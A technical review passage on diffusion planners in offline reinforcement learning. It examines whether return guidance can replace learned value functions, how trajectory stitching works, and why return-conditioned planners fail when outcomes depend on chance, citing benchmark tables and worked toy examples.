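Anyone with a trained Decision Diffuser could run the same seven-request sweep without changes and compare the result with the 28.6 that a constant policy would get.

The attention problem probably doesn't affect Decision Diffuser, which has no attention weights that could concentrate on the states. Its convolutional network instead adds the encoded return to the activations in every block. Tanaka and colleagues' design has a similar component, which rescales and shifts each representation. When they removed it, the error on Hopper medium-replay rose from 36 to 93 per cent of Decision Transformer's, compared with 59 per cent when they removed the other component. If Decision Diffuser tracks the requested return poorly, the redundancy between label and history is a more likely cause.

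Doctor's selection rule would be easy to add to Diffusion Veteran, which already generates 50 plans and uses a critic to estimate their returns. Choosing the plan whose estimate is closest to a requested return, instead of the plan with the highest estimate, would let users request a return without a return label or retraining. This would work best for returns that are common in the recordings. For rare returns, none of the 50 plans might be close to the request, and a return label could help by shifting the candidates towards it.

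Q-Align DT's penalty would be harder to transfer to a diffusion planner. It requires predicting the action under two different requested returns for each training example. A transformer predicts an action in one pass, while Decision Diffuser needs 200. Applying the penalty to the clean plan estimated from a single denoising step would take less compute, but that estimate is crude at high noise levels.

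Unlike these transformers, a diffusion planner also has a guidance weight, and its tracking curve changes with that weight. In the Gaussian example, a higher weight always brings the achieved return closer to the request. But where returns depend entirely on the plan, ordinary conditional sampling may already deliver the requested return, and a weight above 1 could then make the planner overshoot high requests and undershoot low ones. The weight that gives the highest score at a request of 1 may therefore be a poor choice for a user who wants a robot to walk at half speed.

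## Can return guidance replace a learned value function?

Offline methods usually use dynamic programming to find behaviour better than any single recording. They work out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, as the chained updates of a Q-function do. Ajay and colleagues hypothesise that classifier-free guidance with reduced noise performs dynamic programming implicitly, by picking out the best behaviour in the recordings and stitching pieces of it into high-return trajectories without estimating a value. If so, a planner would get the benefits of stitching and avoid the errors of learned values.

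The evidence suggests that diffusion models can join pieces of recorded trajectories without a value function, but that a return label doesn't reliably indicate which pieces to join.

### The argument for guidance

Most recorded runs are mediocre, so a model trained on them still produces some mediocre behaviour when conditioned on a high return. Guidance amplifies whatever distinguishes the high-return runs, and sampling with less noise keeps the samples close to the most probable trajectories. Ajay and colleagues report that the resulting trajectories correspond to the best behaviour in the dataset.

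Reducing noise can't select good trajectories by itself, because the most probable trajectory in a dataset of mediocre runs is also mediocre. In the paper's Hopper test, removing the noise completely gave the lowest of three scores. If return guidance replaces dynamic programming, good trajectories must be selected mostly by conditioning on the return label.

In an appendix, Ajay and colleagues compare their classifier-free guidance with guidance by a Q-function. They call the two theoretically equivalent but expect classifier-free guidance to work better in practice, because its network is trained to generate conditionally, whereas a Q-function steers a model trained only to generate unconditionally. They also note that a Q-function can steer the plan towards actions missing from the dataset whose value it overestimates.

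Classifier-free guidance is equivalent to guidance by a classifier that predicts the return label. This classifier estimates how often recorded runs similar to the candidate plan earned the requested return, whereas a Q-function trained by dynamic programming estimates how much the agent can earn if it acts well from now on. Even with perfect networks, the two estimates can rank plans differently.

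Ajay and colleagues cite only papers about image generation to support the superiority of classifier-free guidance. In Lu and colleagues' later experiments with planners, classifier-free guidance performed better than classifier guidance in Kitchen but worse in AntMaze and Maze2D.

The concern about learned values has better support, because picking the highest-scoring of hundreds of plans can favor one whose value the critic overestimates. But Ki and colleagues, who measured this effect, also describe classifier-free guidance as unreliable when the requested label differs from those in training. Dropping the value function therefore doesn't remove the risk of extrapolation error, which can appear in the plan instead of the value estimate.

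### Joining two paths

Ajay and colleagues illustrate implicit dynamic programming with a point mass in an open Maze2D arena. The reward at each step is the negative distance to a point C. The training data consists of 500 trajectories from A to B and 500 from B to C, none longer than 50 steps. At test time the agent starts at A and has to reach C as quickly as possible.

A figure shows the agent joining the two kinds of path. Ajay and colleagues give no success rate or return for this example, and no comparison with another method.

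The example shows that an agent can complete a journey that no recording contains. It is weak evidence for dynamic programming, because every recorded path that leaves B goes to C, so the agent never has to choose between a good and a bad continuation. Replanning might also explain the result, since an agent could follow an ordinary A-to-B plan and then generate an ordinary B-to-C plan. Diffuser had also produced its V-shaped paths without return labels.

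A harder test would add recordings that go from B to a dead end or take a slow detour to C. Running the same network with the label blank would then show how much of the success is due to the requested return.

Kitchen offers better evidence for stitching, although Lu and colleagues didn't present it that way. No run in the "mixed" dataset completes all four sub-tasks, so an average score above 75 would mean that the agent sometimes completed all four when no recorded run had. Decision Diffuser scored only 65. Lu and colleagues' planner with classifier-free guidance averaged 88.6 over the two Kitchen datasets, and since no score can exceed 100, it must have scored at least 77.2 on the mixed one. A return-guided planner can therefore stitch, at least where the sub-tasks don't compete and finishing another one always adds to the return.

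### Credit for the good half of a poor run

Choosing between pieces is harder when a good piece belongs to a poor run. Suppose all recorded runs pass through the same junction, and half are "red" and half "blue". The environment is deterministic, and rewards are not discounted.

| Run | Reward before the junction | Reward after the junction | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Blue | 0 | 5 | 5 |
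| Red start, blue finish (never recorded) | 4 | 5 | 9 |

If the label is the return of the whole run, every part of a red run is labelled 4, from the excellent start to the useless finish. Requesting the highest recorded return, 5, favours the blue start, and a larger guidance weight favours it more strongly.

Labelling each stretch with its return-to-go corrects only the choice of route after the junction. There the labels are 0 and 5, so the model can learn that the blue finish is better. At the start the labels are still 4 and 5, so the agent still takes the blue route and earns 5. A user could request 9, but no stretch in the training data has that label.

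Dynamic programming finds the correct values in two updates. The first sets the junction's value to 5, the larger of 0 and 5. The second sets the red start's value to 4 + 5 = 9 and the blue start's to 0 + 5 = 5.

A diffusion planner could still generate the red start with the blue finish, because its convolutions mostly enforce consistency between neighbouring states. But it is trained only to reproduce recorded trajectories, and a model that fitted them perfectly would never generate this combination. Any stitching therefore comes from how the network generalises, and the training loss does not direct that generalisation towards higher returns.

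The problem is smaller if the recorded behaviour sometimes switches colour at the junction, because some runs then earn 9 and the training data include examples with that label. This is the return coverage condition again, and it is harder to meet on long tasks. If there are ten junctions and an even chance of a good choice at each, on average only one run in 1,024 makes a good choice at all ten. Dynamic programming needs each good segment to appear in the data, but the segments can come from different runs.

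### Composing overlapping segments

Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, made stitching an explicit part of the planner. Their CompDiffuser divides a long trajectory $\tau$ into $n$ overlapping segments, each of which depends only on its neighbours:

$$p(\tau\mid s_{\text{start}},s_{\text{goal}})\;\propto\;p(\tau_1\mid s_{\text{start}},\tau_2)\left[\prod_{i=2}^{n-1}p(\tau_i\mid\tau_{i-1},\tau_{i+1})\right]p(\tau_n\mid\tau_{n-1},s_{\text{goal}})$$

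CompDiffuser uses one network for all the segments. During training, the network learns to denoise a segment given the noisy overlaps with the segments on either side. To plan, CompDiffuser starts every segment from noise and denoises them together, so that each one adjusts to its neighbours. It then blends the overlaps into a single path. The training recordings only need to cover the individual segments.

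Luo and colleagues compared CompDiffuser with Decision Diffuser on maze data that requires stitching paths together. Each recorded path stays inside one small region of the maze, and the regions overlap by one block. Decision Diffuser reached the goal in 0, 30 and 0 per cent of attempts in the U-shaped, medium and large mazes, while CompDiffuser reached it in 100 per cent of attempts in each. Decision Diffuser's success in the open arena evidently doesn't carry over to mazes with walls and narrow overlaps. These tests specify a goal rather than a return, so they measure how well the planner joins paths, not how well a return label selects them.

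In OGBench, a newer collection of goal-reaching tasks, the recorded paths cover at most four blocks, but a test can require a path of up to 30. The table compares success rates with those of hierarchical implicit Q-learning (HIQL), which learns a value function, and Generative Skill Chaining, an earlier method for composing diffusion models.

| Maze | HIQL | Generative Skill Chaining | CompDiffuser |
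|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Four-legged robot, large | 67 | 66 | 86 |
| Four-legged robot, giant | 21 | 20 | 65 |
| Humanoid, medium | 96 | 92 | 91 |
| Humanoid, large | 31 | 70 | 72 |
| Humanoid, giant | 12 | 5 | 67 |

HIQL does well in the medium mazes and poorly in the giant ones. Dynamic programming can in principle pass value back along any chain of segments, but a learned approximation evidently loses much of that value over a long distance. A good generator can therefore stitch segments better than a learned value function on long-distance tasks.

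CompDiffuser leads partly because its planning problem is simpler. In these tests it plans only the robot's horizontal position, and an inverse dynamics model turns the planned positions into actions. When Luo and colleagues had it also plan the four-legged robot's joint angles and velocities, its success rate fell from 86 to 66 per cent in the large maze, where it then matched HIQL, and from 65 to 28 per cent in the giant maze.

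CompDiffuser's planner also has an easier task than maximising return, because the goal fixes where the path ends and any path that gets there counts as a success. In the red and blue example, every combination leads through the junction to the end, so a goal would not favour the one worth 9. The user also sets the rough path length by choosing the number of segments. In a giant point-mass maze, 9 or 10 segments worked best and anything from 7 to 12 gave similar results, but with too many, the path doubled back on itself to use up the spare states.

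### Using a learned advantage as the label

Guidance can also work with a value function. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, keep classifier-free guidance but change the label. Their method, CFGRL, generates a single action instead of a plan, and the label depends on the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state:

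$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

They prove that if $\hat\pi$ is the recorded policy and $f$ is non-negative and increases with the advantage, then the policy

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,f\big(A(s,a)\big)^{w}$$

earns at least as much as $\hat\pi$ for any $w\ge 0$. The reason is that the new policy shifts probability from below-average to above-average actions in every state. Guidance with weight $w$ is a way of sampling from this product, with the recorded policy as the unconditional model.

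In the experiments, the label is 1 if a learned advantage is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. This solves the credit problem in the red and blue example if the value function has learned that the junction is worth 5, because the red start then gets the label 1 even though it comes from the poorer run.

Frans and colleagues gave every method the same Q-function and compared different ways of turning it into a policy. CFGRL averaged 36.8 over nine OGBench tasks, compared with 27.8 for the best alternative, a diffusion model that imitates recorded actions in proportion to their estimated advantage. On eight robot-arm tasks, CFGRL averaged 56.3 compared with 45.6, and did at least as well on each task. The robot-arm results are more convincing because the OGBench scores vary a lot between seeds (75.0 with a standard deviation of 43.3 in one maze).

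With a label of 0 or 1, raising $f$ to a power changes nothing, so in theory the guidance weight shouldn't matter. Frans and colleagues found that varying it could still improve performance. The extra gain must come from something outside the theorem, such as the difference between guided denoising and exact sampling from the product.

Frans and colleagues also tested a version without a learned value function, in which the label is a goal. They show that ordinary imitation with a goal label already contains a value function of a kind:

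$$\pi(a\mid s,g)\;\propto\;\hat\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_{\hat\pi}(s,a,g)$$

Here $Q_{\hat\pi}$ measures how likely the recorded policy was to reach the goal $g$ after action $a$, with later arrivals counting for less. A guidance weight above 1 favours actions with higher $Q_{\hat\pi}$ more strongly. Raising the weight from 1 to 3 increased the success rate on 17 of 24 tasks and lowered it on three. In a giant point-mass maze, the success rate rose from 4 to 30 per cent.

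This version comes close to what Ajay and colleagues intended, because one network improves the policy without a second one to estimate values. But it amounts to a single step of policy improvement, because the implied values are those of the recorded behaviour, not of the better behaviour that guidance produces.

Suppose agents that turned left reached the goal 30 per cent of the time, whatever they did next. Agents that turned right reached it only 10 per cent of the time, because most of them took a wrong turn later. Guidance therefore favours turning left. A second round of improvement would account for the agent now avoiding the wrong turn, and would favour turning right. Dynamic programming repeats this calculation until the values stop changing, whereas guidance does it once, however large the guidance weight. A return label has the same limitation, since it reflects how often the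 recorded behaviour went on to earn that return.

Frans and colleagues say their method doesn't replace full reinforcement learning. When the label is a learned advantage, guidance turns values into actions, but the values must still come from another source.

### Adding values when a plan becomes an action

*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) argues against relying on a plan's return. A high-return plan describes one possible continuation, so its return doesn't estimate the average return the agent can expect after taking the plan's first action. The denoising loss also doesn't propagate values backwards, so it doesn't rank the actions that could lead to the same next state.

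Their objection is weaker in a deterministic environment, where one feasible plan with a high return proves that the return is attainable. Even there, the plan has to extend far enough to include the rewards in question, and Decision Diffuser's locomotion plans end too early to include most of them.

An and Zhou bring in values at the point where an inverse dynamics model chooses an action. The model learns from recorded transitions, so by Bayes' rule the probability it gives to an action, given the current state $s$ and the planned state $g$, is

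$$p(a\mid s,g)\;\propto\;P(g\mid s,a)\;p_B(a\mid s)$$

The first factor is the probability that the action leads to the planned state. The second, the behaviour prior, is how often the action appears in the recordings. When several actions could carry out the plan, an ordinary inverse dynamics model therefore gives the highest probability to the most common one, whether or not it is the best.

An and Zhou replace the prior $p_B$ with a policy $p_Q$ trained to favour actions with high Q-values:

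$$p^*(a\mid s,g)\;\propto\;P(g\mid s,a)\;p_Q(a\mid s)\;\propto\;p(a\mid s,g)\,\frac{p_Q(a\mid s)}{p_B(a\mid s)}$$

Suppose a common action leads to the planned state with probability 0.8 and a rare one with probability 0.6. If the common action appears nine times as often as the rare one in the recordings, the ordinary model chooses it 92 per cent of the time. If the value-trained policy gives the rare action four times the probability of the common one, the new model chooses the rare action 75 per cent of the time.

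The second form of the equation is the useful one, because nobody has to estimate $P(g\mid s,a)$. An and Zhou train a diffusion inverse dynamics model with conditioning dropout on the planned state, so one network supplies both $p(a\mid s,g)$ and $p_B$. The policy $p_Q$ comes from Diffusion Q-learning. At each noise level, the training-free version, DPDP-inf, adds up three noise estimates:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_I(a_k,g)+\epsilon_Q(a_k)-\epsilon_B(a_k)$$

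This resembles classifier-free guidance, with the difference between the value-trained policy and recorded behaviour as the guidance term. Denoising with the sum doesn't sample exactly from $p^*$, so after each step DPDP-inf also makes a small correction by moving the action along the combined gradient and adding fresh noise. The other version, DPDP-ft, fine-tunes the inverse dynamics model to prefer actions drawn from $p_Q$ over actions drawn from $p_B$.

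The starting planner is a version of Diffusion Veteran. The table shows average D4RL scores over five seeds.

| Tasks | Value-trained policy alone | Planner alone | DPDP-inf | DPDP-ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 88.8 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.3 |
| AntMaze | 81.4 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D | 158.2 | 159.5 | 168.9 | 167.4 |

In locomotion, the planner gains about a point, and the value-trained policy still does better without a plan. An and Zhou explain that the planned transition already determines most of the action. Their locomotion plans have a stride of 1, which leaves little choice of action. In the mazes, the next planned state is 15 or 25 time steps away, and many first actions can lead to it.

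The Maze2D improvement has the strongest support. DPDP-inf gains 5.9 to 13.1 points on the three layouts, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 or less. The gain falls to about five points when compared with the score of 163.6 that Lu and colleagues published for Diffusion Veteran.

An and Zhou also tried a simpler way to use the Q-function, sampling 16 actions from the ordinary inverse dynamics model and executing the one with the highest value. This raised the Maze2D average to 163.0, a gain a little over a third as large as DPDP-inf's. They write that it improved the score on every layout, but the score on the largest fell from 203.1 to 200.2, which is well within the margin of error.

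The AntMaze evidence is weaker. Most of DPDP-ft's gain comes from one dataset, where the score rose from 79.5 to 92.8. On the other three, the gain averaged 1.6 points. DPDP-inf targets the same action distribution, but its score on that one dataset fell by 1.5 points, so the better prior can't fully explain DPDP-ft's rise.

DPDP-inf's AntMaze average also depends on the number of corrections per noise level. It was 79.2 with none, 82.4 with one, 73.0 with three and 76.7 with five. Only the setting with one correction beat the planner alone. More corrections should bring the samples closer to $p^*$, although An and Zhou note that a fixed step size introduces its own error.

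DPDP doesn't test return guidance directly, because its starting planner has no return label and already uses a critic to choose among 50 plans. It does show that a planner with values for whole plans can still benefit from values for single actions. The same change would work with Decision Diffuser, whose inverse dynamics model also learns from recorded actions, but the locomotion results suggest that the gain would be small with a stride of 1.

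## Why do return-guided planners fail when outcomes depend on chance?

A return label records the total reward from a single run. If chance affects the outcome, some of the highest labels belong to runs in which poor decisions turned out well. A planner conditioned on a high return then copies those decisions, even though it cannot reproduce the luck that made them succeed.

### A sure 5 or a gamble for 10

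Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action always gives a reward of 5. The gamble gives 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 1. The dataset contains 1,000 recorded runs, half with each action, and the state after the action shows the reward. About 50 runs received a reward of 10, and all of them were gambles.

A user who wants the highest return sets the target return to 10. The noise model has learned what runs with that return look like, so it generates a plan in which the next state is a win. Given the starting state and the winning state, the inverse dynamics model outputs the gamble, the only action that ever led from one to the other. The agent therefore gambles and earns 1 on average.

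| Request | Recorded runs with that return | Action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 winning gambles | gamble | 1 |
| 5 | 500 safe runs | safe | 5 |
| 0 | 450 losing gambles | gamble | 1 |
| Blank label | all 1,000 | each half the time | 3 |

Conditioning the planner on the best return has the same result as conditioning it on the worst, and both do worse than leaving the return label blank. More data would not help, because the proportions in the data would stay the same.

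Both networks are accurate. The gamble always won in the runs that earned 10, so it always wins in the plan. The inverse dynamics model can't correct this. An and Zhou applied Bayes' rule to show that the model compares actions by how likely each was to lead to the planned state. Only the gamble leads to that state, so its low chance of success doesn't affect the comparison.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a choice between a sure reward of 10 and a 1 per cent chance of 100. It points out that a good agent should maximise over its own actions and average over everything it can't control. Requesting the highest return effectively maximises over both. A Q-function does better because training it with a squared-error loss makes it estimate the average of the recorded outcomes for each action. It would value the gamble at 1, below the safe action.

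In this example, the user could simply ask for 5. But knowing that 5 is the best request means knowing what each action earns on average, and even the best request can fail if safe and risky actions sometimes earn the same return. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show this with three actions that appear equally often in the data. One always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5, and the last is also a losing gamble. Of the runs that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third the gamble. An agent that copies them earns

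$$\tfrac23\times 1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)=-0.17$$

Paster and colleagues tried a range of target returns with a Decision Transformer, and its best average return was −0.02. CQL, which learns a value function, earned the full 1.

### Why stronger guidance doesn't help

Classifier-free guidance is meant to sample from the density $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)^{\omega}$, where $x$ is the plan, $y$ the requested return and $\omega$ the guidance weight. In the gamble example, a winning plan has the label 10 with probability 1, and every other plan has it with probability 0. Raising 1 or 0 to a positive power changes nothing, so every positive weight leads to the gamble. A larger weight helped in the earlier Gaussian example because better plans also earned more on average, but here the only plans with the requested return start with the worse action.

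A second example from Yang and colleagues shows that planning future states can itself be a disadvantage. An agent chooses between two arms of a slot machine. The good arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the bad arm with probability 0.1, but only 10 per cent of the recorded runs use the good arm. The successful runs are split evenly between the arms, since 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. An agent conditioned on a return of 1 therefore uses each arm half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always choosing the good arm would earn 0.9.

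Guidance would help a policy that generates only the action. At $\omega=2$, the two arms have weights of 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 and 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009, so the policy picks the good arm 90 per cent of the time and earns 0.82. A planner generates the outcome as well. Any plan that includes the payment fits the label perfectly, whichever arm it uses, and the arms remain evenly matched at every weight. (Guided denoising only approximates this density, so a real planner might deviate from an even split.)

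Selecting the best of several unguided plans, as Diffusion Veteran does, has the same flaw. In the gamble example, each unguided plan shows a win with probability 0.05, a safe payment with probability 0.5 and a loss with probability 0.45. If the critic rates each plan by the outcome it shows, the expected returns are as follows.

| Plans compared | Chance that at least one shows a win | Expected return |
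|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 23% | 4.0 |
| 50 | 92% | 1.3 |

When the agent samples five plans, they usually include a safe one and no lucky win, so it chooses well. When it samples 50, at least one almost always contains a lucky win, and the critic picks that plan. The critic's estimate is accurate for the plan as sampled, but the agent can't make the lucky outcome happen. Diffuser's return predictor has the same weakness because it also rates a trajectory with its outcome already included.

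### What planning again can repair

Replanning after each action helps only once the outcome is known. Suppose an agent that has lost the gamble can still collect 2 by abandoning its original plan and taking another route. Replanning then raises the gamble's expected return from 1 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is still less than the safe 5. The agent will gamble again the next time it faces this choice with the same request.

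Replanning can therefore limit the damage from bad luck, but it doesn't stop the agent from choosing plans that depend on good luck. Most published experiments on diffusion planners don't test for this problem, because they disturb the agent's movements without giving it the option to gamble.

### Block pushing with random actions

Ajay and colleagues tested Decision Diffuser on the torque-controlled version of the block-pushing task. At every time step, the environment had probability $p$ of replacing the agent's action with a random one. They collected separate training data for each value of $p$. The scores are percentages of successful attempts, with standard errors.

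| $p$ | Imitation | Diffuser | CQL | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.2 ± 1.5 | 72.4 ± 1.4 | 73.2 ± 2.3 | 84.7 ± 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 49.3 ± 3.6 | 63.2 ± 2.9 | 61.8 ± 3.7 | 77.3 ± 3.1 |
| 0.10 | 25.8 ± 3.8 | 52.3 ± 4.6 | 51.2 ± 4.3 | 53.2 ± 4.1 |
| 0.15 | 15.1 ± 4.3 | 41.6 ± 5.1 | 42.2 ± 5.5 | 41.3 ± 4.9 |

Over a full attempt of 60 time steps, about three actions are random at $p=0.05$ and about nine at $p=0.15$. Decision Diffuser kept its lead when about three actions were random but lost it when about six were.

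Ajay and colleagues attribute the decline to return conditioning, which doesn't distinguish high returns due to good actions from those due to luck. The gamble example shows this can happen, but the experiment doesn't show that it caused the decline. CQL isn't conditioned on a return, yet it ends at the same level as Decision Diffuser. Imitation doesn't use returns either, yet it loses nearly three quarters of its success rate, a larger share than any other method. The simplest explanation is that random torques knock the arm off course, which makes the task harder for every method.

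Decision Diffuser lost 43.4 points, while CQL lost 31.0. Wrongly crediting actions for lucky outcomes could explain the 12.4-point difference, but it is only about 1.5 times its standard error. The recordings also probably contain few lucky successes, because a random torque is much more likely to spoil a push than to complete one. Isolating the effect of mistaken credit would require a task with a risky alternative, such as a hard shove that usually misses but occasionally sends the cube straight into the circle.

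### Adaptive replanning in locomotion

In *Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models*, Zhou, Du and colleagues (2023) asked when a planner should discard its plan. Replanning after every action is slow, and an agent that keeps switching between plans may make little progress with any of them. An agent that replans at fixed intervals can respond too late to a disturbance.

RDM checks whether the current plan is still plausible. After each action, it replaces the planned state with the state the agent actually reached, adds a little noise to the plan, and measures how well the diffusion model can remove that noise. The model does this well for trajectories that resemble its training data, so a poor result suggests that the plan no longer fits the situation. If the mismatch is moderate, RDM repairs the plan with a warm start, which takes 40 denoising steps in the locomotion tests. If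 it is severe, RDM generates a new plan from scratch in 200 steps.

Zhou and colleagues added randomness to the Hopper and Walker2d tasks by replacing 3 per cent of actions with random ones. They left out HalfCheetah because every method did poorly on it. The table also includes Decision Transformer and implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method that learns a value function without evaluating actions that are absent from the dataset.

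| Dataset | IQL | Decision Transformer | Decision Diffuser | RDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium-expert | 48.9 | 52.5 | 49.4 | 59.4 ± 3.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 90.7 | 90.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 ± 2.2 |
| Hopper medium | 47.6 | 49.9 | 45.3 | 53.2 ± 1.2 |
| Walker2d medium | 71.8 | 67.9 | 60.7 | 70.7 ± 3.0 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 55.3 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 57.9 ± 3.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 54.4 | 52.6 | 46.4 | 57.3 ± 3.1 |
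| **Average** | 61.5 | 59.0 | 53.4 | 65.2 |
| **Average without random actions** | 85.7 | 84.4 | 92.9 | – |

The last row averages the scores that Ajay and colleagues list for the same six datasets in the ordinary, deterministic tasks. Decision Diffuser drops from first place to last when chance is introduced, losing 39.5 points, while the other two methods each lose about 25. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that chance especially harms return-guided planners.

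However, Zhou and colleagues gave Decision Diffuser the same total number of denoising steps as RDM. In their comparison of replanning strategies, it replans at fixed intervals, whereas the original Decision Diffuser replans after every action. Some of the 39.5 points therefore probably reflect less frequent replanning. The original might have scored higher, but it would have used more computation.

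Decision Transformer is a better test of return conditioning because it chooses each action after seeing the latest state. It lost 25.4 points, while IQL, which averages over outcomes, lost 24.3. If crediting actions for lucky outcomes were a large problem in these tasks, Decision Transformer should have lost far more than IQL.

There are two plausible reasons why it didn't. Zhou and colleagues describe adding randomness to the transitions but don't mention recording new data. If the methods learned from the original deterministic recordings, there were no lucky returns to mislead them. Luck also tends to average out over a long run. Suppose a run consists of ten choices like the one in the gamble example, and each recorded agent either gambles every time or plays safe every time. A gambler needs at least six wins to beat the safe total of 50, which happens about once in 6,800 runs. The highest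 recorded return would most likely belong to a safe agent, so asking a planner for that return would lead it to play safe.

RDM's lead of 11.8 points over Decision Diffuser shows that the timing of replanning matters when computation is limited. Its lead over IQL is only 3.7 points, and nearly half of that comes from Hopper medium-expert. In the gamble example, RDM would do no better than ordinary replanning, because a plan that assumes a win looks normal until the agent loses.

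RDM's strength is recovering from failed actions. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on three tasks in which a robot arm uses camera images to open a box, close a box or close a fridge. RDM's success rate averaged 77.3 per cent, compared with 61.2 per cent for Decision Diffuser. In one run, the arm failed to open the box, the plan became implausible, and RDM had the arm try again. Without adaptive replanning, the arm carried on as if the box were open.

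RDM also raised the Maze2D average from Diffuser's 119.5 to 159.4, although movement in those mazes involves no chance. The failures there came from the plans, some of which led into walls.

### Randomness inside the planner

Even in a deterministic environment, a diffusion planner can produce a good plan from one sample of starting noise and an impossible plan from another. Two methods with titles about reliability address this kind of randomness.

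*Resisting Stochastic Risks in Diffusion Planners with the Trajectory Aggregation Tree* (Feng, Gu and colleagues, 2024) combines many plans to choose the agent's next state. The method arranges the newest plan and those from earlier time steps in a tree, merging nearly identical states into one node and adding up their weights. Predictions that look less far ahead have larger weights. The agent heads for the next state with the greatest total weight, and the method then removes the branches the agent did not take.

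The tree relies on impossible plans usually being in the minority. Feng and colleagues assume that each planned state is faulty with a probability below one half, independently of the other plans. Under this assumption, the chance that the tree picks a faulty state tends to zero as the number of plans grows. In one maze, 5 of 64 plans from Diffuser went through walls, and the tree filtered out all five. It also raised Decision Diffuser's average success rate in block stacking from 56.6 to 65.1 per cent without retraining.

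Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, add noise to a plan, let the diffusion model restore it, and call the average distance between the original and restored plans the restoration gap. The gap is small for a path along a corridor but tends to be larger for a path through a wall, because the model usually restores that to a different path. A second network learns to predict the gap, and its gradient steers denoising towards plans with a small gap. With this guidance, Diffuser's score in the large Maze2D task rose from 123.5 to 135.4, and its average locomotion score from 75.3 to 81.2.

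Lee and colleagues assume that the state and the action fully determine the next state, and Feng and colleagues write their transitions the same way. Their tests use mazes, block stacking and the standard locomotion tasks. The results provide good evidence about faulty plans, but little evidence about environments where a sound plan can fail by chance.

In the gamble example with a requested return of 10, every plan ends in a win, so a vote among the plans always selects the gamble. A vote among unguided plans would select the safe action, because half the plans take it and only 45 per cent end in a loss. But that result depends on how often each action appears in the data. If 60 per cent of the recorded runs were gambles, a loss would be the most common outcome, and the vote would select the gamble because most plans ended in a loss.

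The restoration gap wouldn't reliably help either. Winning breaks no physical rule, and the data include plenty of wins. The gap might be somewhat larger for a win because wins are relatively rare, but penalizing it would also penalize good actions that are rare in the data.

### Removing luck from the label

Paster and colleagues prove which labels an agent can rely on. Let $I(\tau)$ be the label of trajectory $\tau$, such as its return. With unlimited data and perfect training, an agent conditioned on the label $z$ always achieves it if and only if the label carries no information about chance:

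$$p(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=p\big(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},\,I(\tau)=z\big)$$

Knowing the label must not change the odds of what happens after a given sequence of actions. In the gamble example, the label 10 fails this condition because the chance of winning after a gamble is 0.1 overall but 1 among runs with that label. The label 5 meets the condition because the safe action yields 5 whether or not the label is known.

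ESPER replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of similar trajectories. One network sorts the trajectories into clusters, and another is trained to predict the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. The first network learns to choose clusters that reveal which actions the agent took but don't help the second network predict the next state. Each trajectory is then labeled with its cluster's average return, and a transformer learns to act on these labels in the usual way.

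In the gamble example, the ideal clusters are the safe runs, labelled 5, and the gambles, labelled 1. The highest label is now 5, and asking for it produces the safe action. If ESPER put winning and losing gambles in separate clusters, the second network could predict the outcome perfectly, which the training penalises. Putting all 1,000 runs in one cluster would avoid that penalty but would not distinguish the safe action from the gamble.

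Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on their three-action gamble, Connect Four and a simplified version of the sliding puzzle 2048. In Connect Four, the opponent fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20 per cent of the time. Some of the recorded agents always play in that column, which presumably wins only when the opponent doesn't block them. In 2048, the agent earns 1 for making a 128 tile. The table shows each method's best average score, where 1 is the maximum.

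| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-action gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four score for Decision Transformer is uncertain because, according to the same paper's text, the method can't average more than 0.2. The 2048 result is clearer. As the gamble example would suggest, the return-conditioned agent did no better with all 5 million recorded steps than with 5 per cent of them, while ESPER came closer to its requested returns with more data. ESPER also outscored CQL, which learns a value function, on both games. These results come from only three training runs per method.

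Yang and colleagues object that ESPER overlooks random rewards. Its second network predicts states, so if a win appeared only in the reward, the clusters could separate winning gambles from losing ones, and the labels would again be 10, 5 and 0. They also object that different behaviours can have the same average return. For example, if passing an obstacle on the left is as good as passing it on the right, an agent that mixes the two may hit the obstacle.

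**A code without chance.** Yang and colleagues' own method, Dichotomy of Control, conditions the policy on a learned code $z$ that summarises the future of a run. They require that, once the history and the present action are known, the code provides no further information about the reward or the next state:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\,z\mid \tau_{0:t-1},s_t,a_t)=0,\qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\,z\mid \tau_{0:t-1},s_t,a_t)=0$$

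MI is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. If the code were the return, it would provide 0.47 bits of information about the outcome of a gamble, so the constraint rules out using the return as the code. The code can still contain information about which action the agent chose.

To act, the method samples many codes, estimates the average return of runs with each code, and uses the code with the highest estimate. In the gamble example, the code for the safe action has an estimate of 5 and the code for the gamble has an estimate of 1, so the agent chooses the safe action. Yang and colleagues prove that each code's estimate equals the average return the policy will earn with that code, if the data match the environment and the networks have no errors.

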